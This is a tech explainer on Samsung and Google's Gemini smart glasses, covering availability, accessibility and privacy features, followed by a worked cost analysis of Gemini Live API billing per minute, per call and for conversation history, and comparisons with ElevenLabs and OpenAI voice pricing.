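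Pre-orders for Samsung's Android XR smart glasses opened on 12 November (Mehta, 2026, *You can finally pre-order Samsung’s smart glasses with Android XR*). The glasses were still on pre-order on 5 December, so it was too early to tell whether they would go on sale on time.

Warby Parker and Gentle Monster frames will both be sold in the United States, but only Gentle Monster's will be sold in South Korea, according to the Japanese news site ケータイ Watch's *サムスン、Gemini搭載スマートグラスを12月10日に米国・韓国で発売* (2026). Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Live Translate will work on the glasses in both countries from the first day. In the United States, Warby Parker's frames start at $395, and Gentle Monster's range from $449 to $489.

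The Gemini smart glasses are limited to adults with Google accounts from the United States or South Korea, according to Google's small print, quoted in Thesis9's *Can You Buy Samsung and Google’s Gemini Smart Glasses in the UK?* (2026). A British tourist who bought a pair in New York therefore could not set them up with a British account. As worded, the restriction applies to the account rather than the wearer's location, so an American may be able to use the translation on a trip to Japan.

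The glasses have a camera, four microphones and two open-ear speakers, but no display, so the wearer hears translations rather than reading them as captions. The speakers sit close to the microphones, so the new model's echo reduction matters more than it would with sealed earphones.

Blind and low-vision people who wear the glasses will have access to Guided Vision and Aira's human interpreters, and would no longer have to hold up a phone while using a cane. At launch, both services work only when the glasses are paired with an Android phone.

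Google and Samsung say that the system hides bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the picture, and that a light on the frame shows when the camera is recording. If someone covers the light, the camera stops capturing. Reviewers will be able to test the light easily, but will find it harder to confirm that the system hides faces before Gemini receives the picture.

### From the price per token to $0.023 a minute

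Faisal reports that Google kept Gemini 4 Live at the previous generation's rates. The model card gives no price, according to TrustList, but the reported figure matches an older Live model exactly. In August 2026, Google's price list for the Gemini API gave these rates for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live:

| Type of data | Price per million tokens | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Audio the model hears | $3.00 | $0.005 |
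| Audio the model speaks | $12.00 | $0.018 |
| Images and video | $1.00 | $0.002 |
| Text the model reads | $0.75 | |
| Text the model writes | $4.50 | |

At 25 tokens per second, the rate Google gives for its other speech models, a minute of audio is 1,500 tokens. The calculation is then:

Listening: 1,500 × $3 / 1,000,000 = $0.0045

Speaking: 1,500 × $12 / 1,000,000 = $0.018

Total: $0.0225, or about $0.023

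A minute of "active audio" in the press reports therefore means a minute of listening plus a minute of speaking. Gemini 4 Live almost certainly has the same audio prices as Gemini 3.1 Flash Live.

Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI* already listed the same $3 and $12 for Gemini 2.0 Flash's Live API in mid-2025. Since then, Google has raised the price of text from $0.50 to $0.75 per million input tokens and from $2 to $4.50 per million output tokens, and lowered the price of video from $3 to $1.

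Developers could also use the earlier Live model for free within limits, but Google used content from the free tier, though not the paid tier, to improve its products. A clinic testing a voice model should therefore use the paid tier for real patients' calls, or have its staff play the patients.

### What a ten-minute call costs

At $0.023 a minute, a ten-minute call would cost 23 cents only if the model talked the whole time. If the model speaks for five minutes, Google still charges for all ten minutes of incoming sound, because the microphone stays open throughout.

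| Part of the call | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of listening | 15,000 | $0.045 |
| Five minutes of speaking | 7,500 | $0.090 |
| Total | 22,500 | $0.135 |

Two-thirds of the cost comes from the model's speech, so shorter answers save more than muting the microphone. Telling the model to skip its openers could also save a little. At 1.3 seconds each, the openers in 20 replies would total 26 seconds and cost just under a cent.

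Thinking can also add to the cost, because Google charges for thinking tokens at its output prices. If Google bills them as text and the model uses 1,000 before each of 20 replies, they add nine cents, as much as all the speech. The $0.023 figure covers only sound, so it excludes the thinking that Gemini 4 Live used to achieve its best task score, which came with high thinking.

After a monthly free allowance of 5,000 requests, web searches cost $14 per 1,000, or 1.4 cents each. One request can lead to several searches, and Google charges for each one. Three searches would add about four cents to the call, compared with two cents for ten minutes of video.

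The same call should also cost 13.5 cents on Gemini 3.8 Live, although Faisal does not say whether "the previous generation" includes the Extended Thinking version. If it does, the new model is better value for difficult requests. Its higher success rate in simulated customer-service calls would cut the cost per completed task by about 18% if the calls were equally long and used as much thinking.

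### Paying again for the earlier conversation

The model needs the previous 19 exchanges in its context to answer the twentieth question in a call. Developers who use text models normally pay for the whole conversation with every request, because their application resends it each time. A Live session keeps the conversation on Google's server, but Google could still charge for those tokens at every turn.

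If it does, the history soon costs more than the new audio:

History tokens charged = tokens in the whole call × (number of turns − 1) / 2

The formula assumes that all turns are the same length and that the context keeps all the audio from both sides. With 20 turns, the ten-minute call has 22,500 × 19 / 2 = 213,750 history tokens. At $3 per million, these cost 64 cents and raise the total from 13.5 cents to about 78 cents.

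The cost of the history depends heavily on the number of turns. For a ten-minute call, it would be about 30 cents with ten long turns and about $1.32 with 40 short ones. A call in which the customer reads out an order number one digit at a time, and the model confirms each digit, would be unusually expensive.

Context compression can limit this. If the developer kept only the latest 5,000 tokens, or a little over two minutes of the conversation, the history in the 20-turn example would cost about 26 cents.

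A discount for repeated tokens would save more. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, which produces text, Google charges a tenth of the usual input price for tokens it has already processed and stored. The same discount would cut the cost of the history in the example from 64 cents to about six. The August price list had no such discount for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live.

Written instructions add less. A 3,000-token policy for handling bookings, charged as text at each of 20 turns, would add 4.5 cents. To see how Google charges for all this, developers can run two ten-minute test calls, one with five turns and one with 40, and compare the bills.

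### Does Google undercut ElevenLabs by 3.5 times?

Faisal attributes the claim to the technology news site VentureBeat. VentureBeat also reported that OpenAI's "voice stack" costs three times Google's price. Given Google's price of $0.023 per minute, the two ratios imply about $0.08 per minute for ElevenLabs and $0.07 for OpenAI.

Whether the ratio holds for an actual call depends on what counts as a minute. Suppose ElevenLabs charges a flat $0.08 for every minute of the call, no matter who is talking. Ten minutes would cost 80 cents, and the comparison with Google would look like this:

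| What Google's price covers | Google's cost | ElevenLabs' cost relative to Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of listening and ten of speaking | $0.23 | 3.5 times |
| Ten minutes of listening and five of speaking | $0.14 | 5.9 times |
| The same, plus the full history at each of 20 turns | $0.78 | About the same |

The reported ratio of 3.5 is therefore correct for a call in which the model talks throughout. For a more typical call, Google's price could be about a sixth of ElevenLabs's or only slightly lower, depending on how Google bills the conversation history. A company with 10,000 such calls a month would pay Google either about $1,350 or about $7,800, compared with $8,000 for ElevenLabs.

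The prices may also cover different things. Google's rate covers a model that listens, reasons and speaks, but the developer still has to pay for the telephone line and the server that connects the model to a booking system. ElevenLabs sells complete voice agents, so its price may include some of those costs. But if customers have to pay separately for the agent's text model, $0.08 understates the total.

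The implied OpenAI price may include the second model that does GPT-Live-1's reasoning, since VentureBeat refers to a "stack". If OpenAI also charges by the token, its price would fall when the model speaks less and rise as the conversation history grows, much as Google's does. Google's price advantage over OpenAI would then depend less on the length and rhythm of the call than its advantage over a flat rate does.

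### The price of translation

In its August price list, Google charges $3.50 per million tokens of incoming audio and $21 per million tokens of translated speech for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. At 25 tokens per second, the total is $0.0368 per minute, about 63% more than Gemini 4 Live.

The price of Gemini 4 Live Translate is less certain, because Faisal mentions unchanged prices only for Gemini 4 Live. If Google has kept the old rate for this model too, translating an hour-long lecture would cost about $2.21. An interpreter speaks for most of the time that the speaker does, so the full per-minute rate predicts the bill much better than it does for a conversation. Offering the lecture in five languages would probably require five sessions, which would cost about $11 in total.

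These charges apply to developers who build their own products with the API. People who use Google's Translate app don't pay by the minute, and Meet users pay for a Google AI subscription.
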